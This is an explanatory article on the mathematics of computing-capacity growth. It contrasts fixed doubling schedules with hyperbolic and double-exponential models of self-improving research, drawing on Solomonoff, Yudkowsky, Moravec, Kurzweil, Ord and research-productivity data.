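# Would doubling computing capacity on a fixed schedule produce an explosion in computation?

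## What doubling every year, every month or every day would do

Computing capacity is the number of operations a stock of computers can perform per second. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), each of which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. The capacity of computers that train and run AI systems is often given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

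If computing capacity doubled every year, every month or every day, the totals would soon differ enormously. But all three schedules follow the same exponential curve at different speeds, and capacity never becomes infinite on any of them. Whether any of them counts as an "explosion" depends on which of the word's several meanings one has in mind.

### Stock, additions, chip speed and price-performance

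Talk of "computing growth" can refer to four quantities, each of which can double at its own pace.

The stock is all the capacity that exists at a given moment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the figure of 15 million, estimates it by adding up the dedicated AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have shipped, which excludes the processors in phones and laptops. Epoch AI converts between chips by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A comparison at 16 bits would usually give the same ratio, because a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. The estimate includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, as well as chips that have gone out of service. Including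 retired chips makes little difference while growth is fast. If the stock doubles every year, chips more than five years old make up only 1/32 of it, about 3%.

Additions are the capacity that manufacturers deliver in a given quarter or year, and the stock is their running total. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing tripled during 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. If factories add as much capacity this year as already exists and then hold their output steady, the stock doubles this year, then grows by a half, a third and a quarter over the next three years. The stock can therefore keep doubling on a fixed schedule only if factory output keeps doubling too.

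Reports often blur the distinction between total computing capacity and the capacity sold each quarter. Epoch AI once described "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3 times a year, but it fitted the trend line to quarterly sales, according to the method note in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a doubling every nine months, is explicitly for the computing power of chips sold each quarter.

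Total computing capacity depends on how many chips buyers install as well as how fast each chip is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes single systems of more than 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs shipped through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% and their combined computing power doubled. More chips account for a factor of about 1.65, and better chips for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

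Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. The capacity that buyers add in a year equals their hardware spending multiplied by price-performance, so a doubling can come from better engineering, more money, or both. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a market commentary by Heffernan that relays Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the peak speed of a chip has grown about 36% a year over the long record and that the performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a good part of that growth must have come from larger budgets.

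The measured growth also depends on the unit. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold on Epoch AI's index of "agentic inference", the work of running AI models that carry out long tasks. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) attributes the gap to features that a count of operations misses, such as the size and speed of a chip's memory. The index is a calculated estimate, and when Epoch AI checked it against one real model, the newest Nvidia chips delivered about half the predicted throughput. The three schedules below apply to the stock of computing capacity, measured in peak operations per second. This is the simplest available measure, but it does not guarantee useful work.

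### The arithmetic of a fixed doubling time

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double. When that time stays constant the growth is exponential, and the capacity after a time t is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

where C₀ is the capacity at the start and T is the doubling time. The exponent t/T simply counts the doublings.

Doubling on a fixed schedule also means always growing in proportion to the current size. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay for Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account whose balance, growing at 1% a year, doubles in about 70 years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips, is often stated as a doubling every 18 months, or about 60% growth a year.

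In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and that the number was expected to double roughly every nine months. The end of 2028 was then a little over 28 months away, which allows about 3.2 doublings. The formula gives a factor of about 9, close to the tenfold rise in the article.

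For the three schedules, the formula gives these multiples of the starting capacity:

| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 1 year | After 10 years | Time to grow 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 2 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| One month | about 2 | 4,096 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 10 months |
| One day | 1.07 × 10^9 | 7.5 × 10^109 | about 10^1,099 | 10 days |

If capacity started at 15 million H100-equivalents, doubling every year would bring it to about 15 billion after a decade, nearly two for every person now alive. Doubling every month would bring it to about 61 billion after one year. Doubling every day would reach that figure in twelve days and would multiply capacity by about 10^110 in a year, far more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10^80.

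The rows differ only in time scale. Time enters the formula only through the ratio t/T, so one year of monthly doubling produces the same growth as 12 years of yearly doubling, and one year of daily doubling produces the same growth as 365 years of yearly doubling. Any feature of the daily curve, such as a point where it turned vertical, would also have to appear later on the yearly curve.

Each doubling also adds as much capacity as existed before it. A stock that starts at 1 grows by 1, then 2, then 4, then 8, and the total just before the addition of 8 is 8. Most of a fast-growing stock is therefore always new. Under yearly doubling, three quarters of the capacity at any moment was added in the previous two years. Epoch AI relies on this effect when it leaves older chips out of its database, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips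 lasted forever.

In the lecture *What Next?*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1999) reasoned from Moore's law that if computing doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will bring as much new processing power as all the processors built until then. Moore's law describes individual chips, but Gray's conclusion is about all processors combined, so it also requires that makers keep selling at least as many chips as before. Gray did not state this assumption, though it was easy to accept in 1999.

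Gray also made the point using the area under the curve, which measures work done rather than machines built. Suppose the schedule has been running for a long time and every computer always works at full speed. All past operations then add up to C₀ × T / ln 2, or about 1.44 × C₀ × T, and the next doubling time adds exactly the same amount. Under yearly doubling, the coming year would therefore contain as much computation as all of previous history, and the year after that would contain twice as much. Today's machines, without additions, could repeat all past computation in about 17 months.

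### Why the curve never turns vertical

A vertical stretch on a graph of capacity against time would mean that capacity passed every finite level by a single date. This cannot happen with a fixed doubling time, whether it is a year or a day, because capacity starts at a finite C₀ and doubles only a finite number of times before any given date. Capacity reaches a target M at t = T × log₂(M/C₀), and this date moves later without limit as M grows. Capacity could become infinite in a finite period only if the doubling time shrank quickly enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into that period, as in hyperbolic growth.

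At any moment, capacity C with doubling time T grows at the rate C × (ln 2)/T. Under yearly doubling, this slope is always about 69% of current capacity per year. It increases without limit, but only because capacity does.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight line that rises by one doubling in every period T. The line for daily doubling is 365 times as steep as the line for yearly doubling, but both are straight.

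Exponential growth plotted on ordinary axes is misleading because a constant growth rate can look like a sudden takeoff. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Sidebar* (2016) plots the sales of an imaginary startup that begin at $1,000 and double every year for twelve years. The curve looks almost flat and then rises nearly vertically, though the growth rate is 100% throughout. The shape doesn't depend on how fast the growth is. Portland State University's *J curve* shows the same shape in a model of human population over 7,000 years, where the population grows at a constant 0.22% a year and doubles about every 315 years.

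An exponential curve has no point where growth takes off, although many readers of such charts look for this "knee". Where the curve appears to take off depends on the last year shown. Suppose the knee is defined as the point where the drawn line reaches an angle of 45 degrees. On a square chart of yearly doubling over ten years, with a vertical axis that ends at the final value, the knee falls a little after year 7. On a chart of the same size drawn the same way for twenty years, it falls a little after year 16. The earlier knee now lies on a part of the curve that looks flat, at about 0.014% of the chart's height, although the growth is the same in both charts.

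This happens because moving along an exponential curve is the same as changing its vertical scale. Yearly doubling multiplies everything by 1,024 in ten years, and dividing the new values by 1,024 gives the original curve again. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on Felten's essay, observed that an exponential therefore looks the same from every point on it. People who have lived through thirty doublings see a flat past and a steep future, and their grandparents could have drawn a chart with the same shape.

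A steep rise is poor evidence of exponential growth. Laboratorium's *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006), a blog post about loose use of the word "exponentially", points out that almost any function fits two data points, one small and one large. It also gives the example of a quantity that multiplies by 1.0000001 in each period, which is exponential growth even though the quantity takes nearly seven million periods to double.

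### Three meanings of "explosion"

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would design ever better machines. He gave no growth equation in that passage, and later writers have used the term for at least three different growth patterns.

The strictest definition of an explosion is reaching an infinite value at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. By this standard, none of the three schedules explodes, however short the doubling time. Felten saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, since the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the mathematics of such growth more seriously, but he too doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. He writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the infinity is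 a feature of a model, and that something in the real process will probably stop it from following the model that far.

A looser meaning is a growth rate that keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. This super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, including daily doubling, but it need not reach infinity at any date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite for every t. Doubling on a fixed schedule does not meet this definition because its growth rate never rises.

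Felten claimed that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially, meaning at a rising growth rate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Gray reported that computing performance per dollar also grew at a rising rate, doubling every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Given these examples, Felten's generalisation looks too strong. But they don't refute his conclusion about a literal singularity, because a growth rate can rise for centuries without producing an infinite value, and Christiano himself expected the rise to stop at some point.

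Christiano added that if growth rates rose very far, most people would call the result a singularity regardless of the mathematics. This is close to the meaning of "explosion" that matters most in practice, an effective explosion, in which growth stays finite but is too large and too fast for people to respond to. There is no agreed numerical threshold for this, so this reference uses its own, a thousandfold rise within a year.

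A factor of 1,000 is 2 to the power 9.97, so capacity must double almost ten times to grow that much in a year, or about once every 37 days. Any fixed doubling time of about five weeks or less therefore counts as an effective explosion. The exact threshold matters little because the doubling time depends only on its logarithm. A hundredfold threshold would raise the longest qualifying doubling time to about eight weeks, and a ten-thousandfold threshold would lower it to about four.

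Doubling every year multiplies computing capacity by only 2 in a year, far short of the yardstick of 1,000. It takes ten years to produce a thousandfold rise, the pace Gray reported for price-performance from 1985. His lecture describes an industry that must constantly redefine itself but could still sensibly set research goals a decade or more ahead. Doubling every month multiplies capacity by about 4,000 in a year, roughly four times the yardstick. An organisation that reviewed its plans every quarter would have eight times as much computing at each review as at the last. Doubling every day produces a thousandfold rise in ten days.

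An explosion in one of the three senses need not be an explosion in the others. Monthly doubling is an effective explosion, although its growth rate is constant and it never reaches an infinite value. In Christiano's example, the growth rate of population rises during its early history, but there is no explosion in any practical sense. Ord's accelerating series has both a rising growth rate and an effective explosion. Compounding its monthly rates from the third month to the fourteenth gives a rise of about 1,300 times within a year, again without reaching an infinite value.

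Monthly doubling does occur in parts of the computing economy. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on AI coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. Such spending can grow when a larger share of existing machines is used for agents, but the world's total computing capacity can double only if someone builds as much hardware as already exists.

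In practice, the effect of the faster schedules depends on how long they could run. Gray noted that *E. coli* bacteria double every 20 minutes and that something eventually limits their growth. Without a limit, one cell would become about 5 × 10^21 in a day, more than any flask could hold. But a thousandfold rise takes only ten doublings, which the bacteria complete in three hours and twenty minutes. An effective explosion in computing would likewise need only about ten consecutive doublings within a year, though the last alone would require building about 500 times today's stock in five weeks or less.

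## How shrinking doubling times lead to infinity at a finite date

Unlike a fixed schedule, doubling times that shrink fast enough can make capacity infinite at a finite date. The usual reason for expecting them to shrink is that computers might take over the research that improves computers. Faster machines would then do the research faster, so every doubling of their speed would shorten the wait for the next one. Several people have modeled this idea mathematically, and capacity becomes infinite in some of their models but not in others.

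### Solomonoff's equations

An early worked model is in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Ray Solomonoff was a physicist by training who had spent his career on the mechanisation of inductive reasoning. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and equally capable machines together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machines that work as computer scientists. His two equations are

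dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The community grows as fast as the budget can buy artificial members, and price-performance improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff took four years as the normal doubling time of price-performance, so the constant of proportionality, A, is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 a year. If the community stayed at its original size (c = 1), price-performance, x, would double every four years indefinitely. When the community is twice that size, x doubles in two years.

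Putting the equations together gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square produces the infinity. By the time a large community has doubled in size, its research has roughly quadrupled the computing power a dollar buys, so the same budget adds new members about four times as fast. For any positive R, however small, c becomes infinite after a finite time.

At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff reported a time to infinity of 4.62 years for this case, 11.11 years for a tenth of the spending and 21.51 years for a hundredth. An exact solution of his equation gives slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity by only about 17 years because falling prices offset most of the cut.

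He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the "infinity point" 11 years later, in about 2036.

### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known version of the argument in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a November 1996 post to a futurists' mailing list. His version does not depend on a budget. He started from the rule that computing power doubles every two years, which he took to mean two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the calendar time they need for the same work. He concluded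 that computing power would become infinite four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence.

Two days later Yudkowsky announced an essay on the subject, *Staring Into The Singularity*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a passage from it that gives the successive doubling times as two years, one year, six months, three months and one and a half months, and 2021 as the year in which computing speeds would match the raw processing power of a human brain. The passing of 2021 didn't test the argument, because the series starts only when computers can do the research. On the mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky needed a better argument for why computing power should keep doubling every two subjective years (Hanson, 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*).

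The sum of the series is easy to find. Call it S:

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …. Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because each takes half of the time left.

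This also gives the shape of the curve. After n doublings, capacity is 2ⁿ times its starting value and 4/2ⁿ years remain. Capacity has doubled each time the remaining time has halved, so their product never changes:

C × (4 − t) = 4 × C₀

Writing t* for the final date in place of 4 and rearranging,

C(t) = C₀ / (1 − t/t*)

This curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at t*. A tenfold rise from any point on the curve takes nine tenths of the time remaining until t*.

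The same curve follows from a differential equation. If the speed of research is proportional to C, then the percentage growth rate is also proportional to C, and the absolute rate is proportional to C²:

dC/dt = kC²

Dividing by C² and integrating from the start gives 1/C₀ − 1/C = kt. Solving for C produces the hyperbola, with t* = 1/(kC₀). (C here can be the speed of each machine or the capacity of the whole stock. The two move together as long as the number of machines stays the same.)

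In Yudkowsky's series, researchers keep their old speed until a doubling is complete, whereas the equation assumes that every small gain speeds up research immediately. A steady two-year doubling corresponds to continuous growth at about 35% a year. If the equation starts at that rate, computing capacity reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9, rather than 4. To reach infinity at four years, growth must start at 25% a year. Both versions reach infinity only because they let the researchers' waiting time shrink without limit, which real design and manufacture may not allow.

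### How the exponent decides the outcome

The 2 in dC/dt = kC² came from assuming that twice the computing power does research exactly twice as fast. With weaker or stronger returns, the general equation is

dC/dt = kCʳ

Ord describes this as the standard form in economists' models of growth. When r = 0, capacity rises by the same amount every year. When r = ½ it grows with the square of time, and when r = 1 it grows exponentially. For every r above 1 the solution is

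C(t) = C₀ × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(r−1)), where t* = 1/((r − 1) × g)

and g is the percentage growth rate at the start. The table gives each case the same starting rate, 25% a year, so that the exponent alone makes the difference.

| r | Type of growth | Multiple after 3.9 years | t* | Multiple one day before t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.98 | never | – |
| ½ | quadratic | 2.21 | never | – |
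| 1 | exponential | 2.65 | never | – |
| 1.01 | hyperbolic | 2.66 | 400 years | about 3 × 10^516 |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 2.79 | 40 years | about 4 × 10^41 |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 3.81 | 8 years | 8.5 million |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 40 | 4 years | 1,461 |

The date of the singularity moves from the far future to within a few years as r rises from just above 1 to 2. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of only 2 gave a singularity. He then wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found the solution (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity happens later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

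After 3.9 years, the exponential and the curve with r = 1.01 differ by less than 1%, although only the curve with r = 1.01 eventually becomes infinite. A curve with a lower exponent grows more by the last day before it becomes infinite, because it has had much longer to rise. With r = 2, the growth is concentrated at the very end.

The right value of r isn't obvious. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had earlier tried to derive it from assumptions about knowledge. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). For example, a new algorithm might need half the steps, or a new circuit technique might fit twice as many gates into the same space. If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If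 computers instead do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, and V follows the hyperbola with r = 2.

In what he considered the most realistic case, people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with time counted so that the infinity falls at t = 0. The curve is practically exponential long before that date and practically a hyperbola close to it. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens exactly one human-paced doubling time before the infinity. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers contribute a thousandth as much as people about 20 years before the infinity and an equal amount two years before it.

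Moravec thought V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. But he had to weaken the assumption more than he expected to remove the singularity. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, and even with its fourth root. Growth became exponential only when speed was proportional to knowledge, V = W. He also tried V = W², to model knowledge raising both the power of each computer and the number of computers. This also gives a singularity, and corresponds to r = 1.5.

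### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar variables and arrived at a curve that accelerates forever without becoming infinite. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to a book, V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys. He assumed that it is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to it:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

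Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, an ordinary exponential and the same result as Moravec's V = W. But Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time of computing power falling from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by 2005. To explain this he added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially with time:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

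dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The growth rate of knowledge is now itself an exponential function of time, and so W follows a double exponential:

W(t) = W(0) × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

Here the doubling time shrinks by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, for example by half every decade. It eventually becomes as short as one likes, but it never reaches zero. On the hyperbola, the doubling time halves with every doubling, so the halvings come faster and faster as the doublings do.

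This result depends on N growing independently of W. If better computers attracted proportionally more resources, N would be proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², and W would again reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil and Moravec therefore agree about most of the mechanism, but disagree about whether progress in computing drives the growth of the resources behind it or only benefits from that growth.

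Kurzweil offered another derivation that does use feedback. He argued that the value of a network to each member grows with the logarithm of its size, which suggests

dW/dt = W + W ln W

He gave the solution as exp(e^t). Starting from W = 1, the exact solution is exp(e^t − 1), which is smaller by a constant factor. If capacity followed the equation from an initial growth rate of 25% a year, it would grow by a factor of 5.6 in four years, about 72,000 in ten and about 10^64 in twenty.

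Kurzweil knew that any power of W above 1 would produce a singularity. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the trends up to 2005 matched a double exponential. The argument from finite resources is weak because his own curve would also eventually pass any finite limit, and a hyperbola can describe growth well for years before a limit stops it. The real evidence is therefore the fit to the data, which comes from records that cover only part of either curve.

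### The exact condition for infinity

Suppose growth depends on the current level in some way that need not be a power law, dC/dt = f(C). When capacity is C, a small gain dC takes a time dC/f(C). Adding up these times gives the date at which capacity becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dC/f(C), taken from C₀ to infinity

Growth reaches a finite-time singularity if and only if the integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Ord adds that f must stay positive as C increases, because otherwise growth would stall. For f = kCʳ, the integral is finite exactly when r is above 1. Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential therefore leads to a singularity, whereas the general equation also allows faster-than-exponential growth without one.

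Ord's borderline example is f(C) = C log C. This gives faster than exponential growth, because the percentage growth rate, log C, rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(C log C) is log(log C), which also rises without limit, though very slowly, so capacity never becomes infinite at a finite date. It grows as a double exponential, like knowledge in Kurzweil's model. Ord suggests that such a law could arise if AI researchers add to their own numbers and each one's contribution rises as the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. He considers the range of equations between exponential and singular growth narrow, at least when improvements feed back continuously.

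Doubling times make the borderline easier to see. Under C log C, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. Suppose the first takes two years, the second one year, the third eight months and the fourth six months. The first two match Yudkowsky's series, and every later one is still shorter than the one before. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total, so capacity grows enormously but never reaches infinity. Ten doublings take about 5.9 years, a hundred take 10.4 and a thousand take 15. If the doubling times instead shrank as 1/n², to two years, six months, about 2.7 months and so on, the whole infinite series of doublings would take only about 3.3 years.

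In 2003 Moravec showed that small changes to a growth equation can move it across this threshold. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, but raising the bracket to any power above 1 produces one. Multiplying the original right-hand side by 1 + log(1 + log x) instead gives a triple exponential, and another nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, both without a singularity. Each added factor brings the growth closer to the threshold, and raising the last factor to any power above 1 crosses it. Each of these solutions can be written in one line, although Moravec had guessed in 1999 that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate.

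A related condition applies when each generation of machines designs the next in a time inversely proportional to its own speed. According to Ord, Moravec found that a singularity doesn't follow if the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, but does if it is n² times as fast. The threshold lies between them, at n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on through ever more nested logarithms. Machine speed therefore doesn't have to grow exponentially with each generation, but the design time must keep shrinking toward zero.

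The integral in the blow-up condition runs to infinity, so its value depends on f at levels of capacity that nobody has observed. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out a singularity unless one also assumes a form for f. Growth could slow for a while and still reach a singularity, or look hyperbolic and never reach one. A measured exponent above 1 is still weak evidence for a singularity.

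### A hyperbola against monthly doubling

Although the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, doubling on a fixed schedule can be far ahead of it for almost the whole period before then. The table below compares the four-year hyperbola with yearly and monthly doubling from the same starting capacity.

| Time left before t* | Hyperbola | Yearly doubling | Monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
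| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | 6.9 × 10^10 |
| 1 month | 48 | 15 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 1 day | 1,461 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 1 second | 1.3 × 10^8 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 |

One day before t*, the hyperbola has grown 1,461-fold, because four years is 1,461 times as long as the time left. Monthly doubling has completed almost 48 doublings by then, and the hyperbola doesn't overtake monthly doubling until less than half a microsecond before t*. Even yearly doubling stays ahead until fewer than four months remain.

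For most of its course, the hyperbola also grows too slowly for an effective explosion, a thousandfold rise within a year. The curve reaches that rate, measured over the preceding year, only about nine hours before t*.

The comparison partly reflects different starting rates, since the hyperbola takes two years to double for the first time and the monthly schedule takes one month. If the hyperbola's first doubling also took a month, it would reach infinity after two months. From the same starting rate, a hyperbola grows much faster than an exponential. Steady growth at 25% a year would take almost 28 years to produce a thousandfold rise, while the hyperbola would take just under four. For practical purposes, the starting rate matters as much as the type of curve. A claim that growth is "heading for infinity" is therefore little help in predicting next year's growth unless it includes a date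 and a current growth rate.

### What modellers mean by t*

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are ceasing to be valid as the infinity approaches, so he did not forecast infinite computing. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Up to then, this had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see candidates for several more orders of magnitude, but beyond those he had only faith based on past performance.

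He did predict a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years of his example. His equation reaches that factor about six weeks before the infinity, so the forecast depends on most of the curve but not on its last and least believable part. The community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, then about one more year to grow tenfold again. If the equation failed 14 months before the infinity, the community would grow only about tenfold.

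Ord interprets t* in the same way, as a date before which some effect missing from the model must take over. Exponential models in biology also omit an effect that eventually takes over. A population in an empty habitat grows exponentially at first, but overcrowding, whose effect is too small to notice at the start, later levels it off. An accelerating model could likewise omit a term that is negligible at first and still be the best simple description of growth over many orders of magnitude. Ord expects a hyperbolic model to fail sooner than an exponential one, though not necessarily at a lower level of capacity.

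Some quantities can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes. Operations per second are different, because an infinite value would mean doing infinitely many physical operations in a second.

The word "singularity" has added to the confusion, because many people use it for a historical change that doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* describes it as a point where old models must be discarded. In the mailing-list exchange, Leitl (1996) told Yudkowsky's readers in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that the technological singularity was a fuzzy picture of a future too different to predict, not a mathematical singularity.

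Someone who doubts that capacity can become infinite can still use the date. If capacity followed the four-year hyperbola until it hit a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level, growth would stop about 35 hours before t*. With a ceiling a thousand times higher, growth would stop about two minutes before t*. The equation therefore gives nearly the same date for the end of rapid growth whatever the ceiling is, but it can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

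## What the hyperbolic picture assumes about research

The four-year hyperbola takes a good deal about research for granted. On each trip round the research loop, computers do research until they have a design for computers twice as fast. Someone builds the new machines, the software that does the research moves onto them, and work on the next design starts at twice the old pace. The doubling time halves on every trip only if four things are true:

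1. AI does all the research and leaves nothing to people.
2. Doubling the speed or number of the computers doubles the speed of research.
3. Each doubling needs no more research than the one before.
4. Research alone sets the pace, so experiments, equipment and money never hold it up.

The best data contradict the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Correcting it delays the predicted date of infinite computation by less than a year. But if even a small amount of the work doesn't speed up, computation never becomes infinite.

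### How much harder each doubling has become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

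The 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 doublings, and the 21.5th root of 18 is about 1.14, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. If a research workforce of constant size had completed its first doubling in two years, the next two would have taken about 2.3 and 2.6 years, and the first ten would have taken 39 years instead of 20.

But in the hyperbolic picture the researchers also double their speed each time. They have 14% more work to do and do it twice as fast, so each doubling takes 1.14/2, or about 57%, as long as the one before. Starting from two years, the next doublings take about 14 months, 8 months and 4½ months. The whole infinite series adds up to

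2 / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years

The infinity arrives about eight months later than in the original series.

This result doesn't depend much on how one counts research. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures, which put the rise in effort anywhere from 8-fold to 352-fold. The highest figure counts only research at the chip makers Intel and AMD, weighted by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. At that rate, each doubling takes 31% more research than the last, and computation still becomes infinite after 5.8 years. The doubling times would stop shrinking only if the research needed doubled each time, which would mean a rise of about three million-fold over the same 43 years.

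The 14% is more useful as a threshold. Doubling times shrink if each doubling of computing speeds up research by more than 14%, and lengthen if the speedup is smaller.

### Duplicated effort

Economists describe diminishing returns of this kind with the semi-endogenous growth equation, which Ord traces to work by Charles Jones in 1995. With C for the speed of computers and L for the number of researchers, it is

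dC/dt = δ × L^λ × C^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that measures a researcher's productivity, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as C rises. The exponent λ discounts for duplicated effort. If λ is ¾, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, C grows more slowly than exponentially.

If AIs do all the research and their number is proportional to C, then C can take the place of L. The equation becomes dC/dt = kCʳ again, with

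r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β. Bloom and colleagues took λ = 1 as their standard case and estimated a β of 0.2 for Moore's law, so r is about 1.8.

The β for chips is the lowest of any case in which they found research getting harder. Their estimate for the American economy as a whole is 3.4, which means that each doubling of productivity takes more than ten times as much research as the last. If the research workforce only doubled each time, each doubling would take longer than the one before. Research productivity in chips fell fast because firms expanded their research so fast, but the difficulty of research rose unusually little with each doubling. The case for a hyperbola is therefore much better for chips than for most other technologies.

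A lower λ doesn't undermine that case, because λ and β have to fit the same historical record. If much of the 18-fold increase in effort was duplication, useful research rose by less than 18 times, so ideas must have been getting harder to find at a slower rate. When Bloom and colleagues set λ to ¾, their estimate of the yearly fall in research productivity shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. Fitting the record requires β to be about 0.19λ, so r is about 1 + 0.81λ, which is above 1 for every positive λ.

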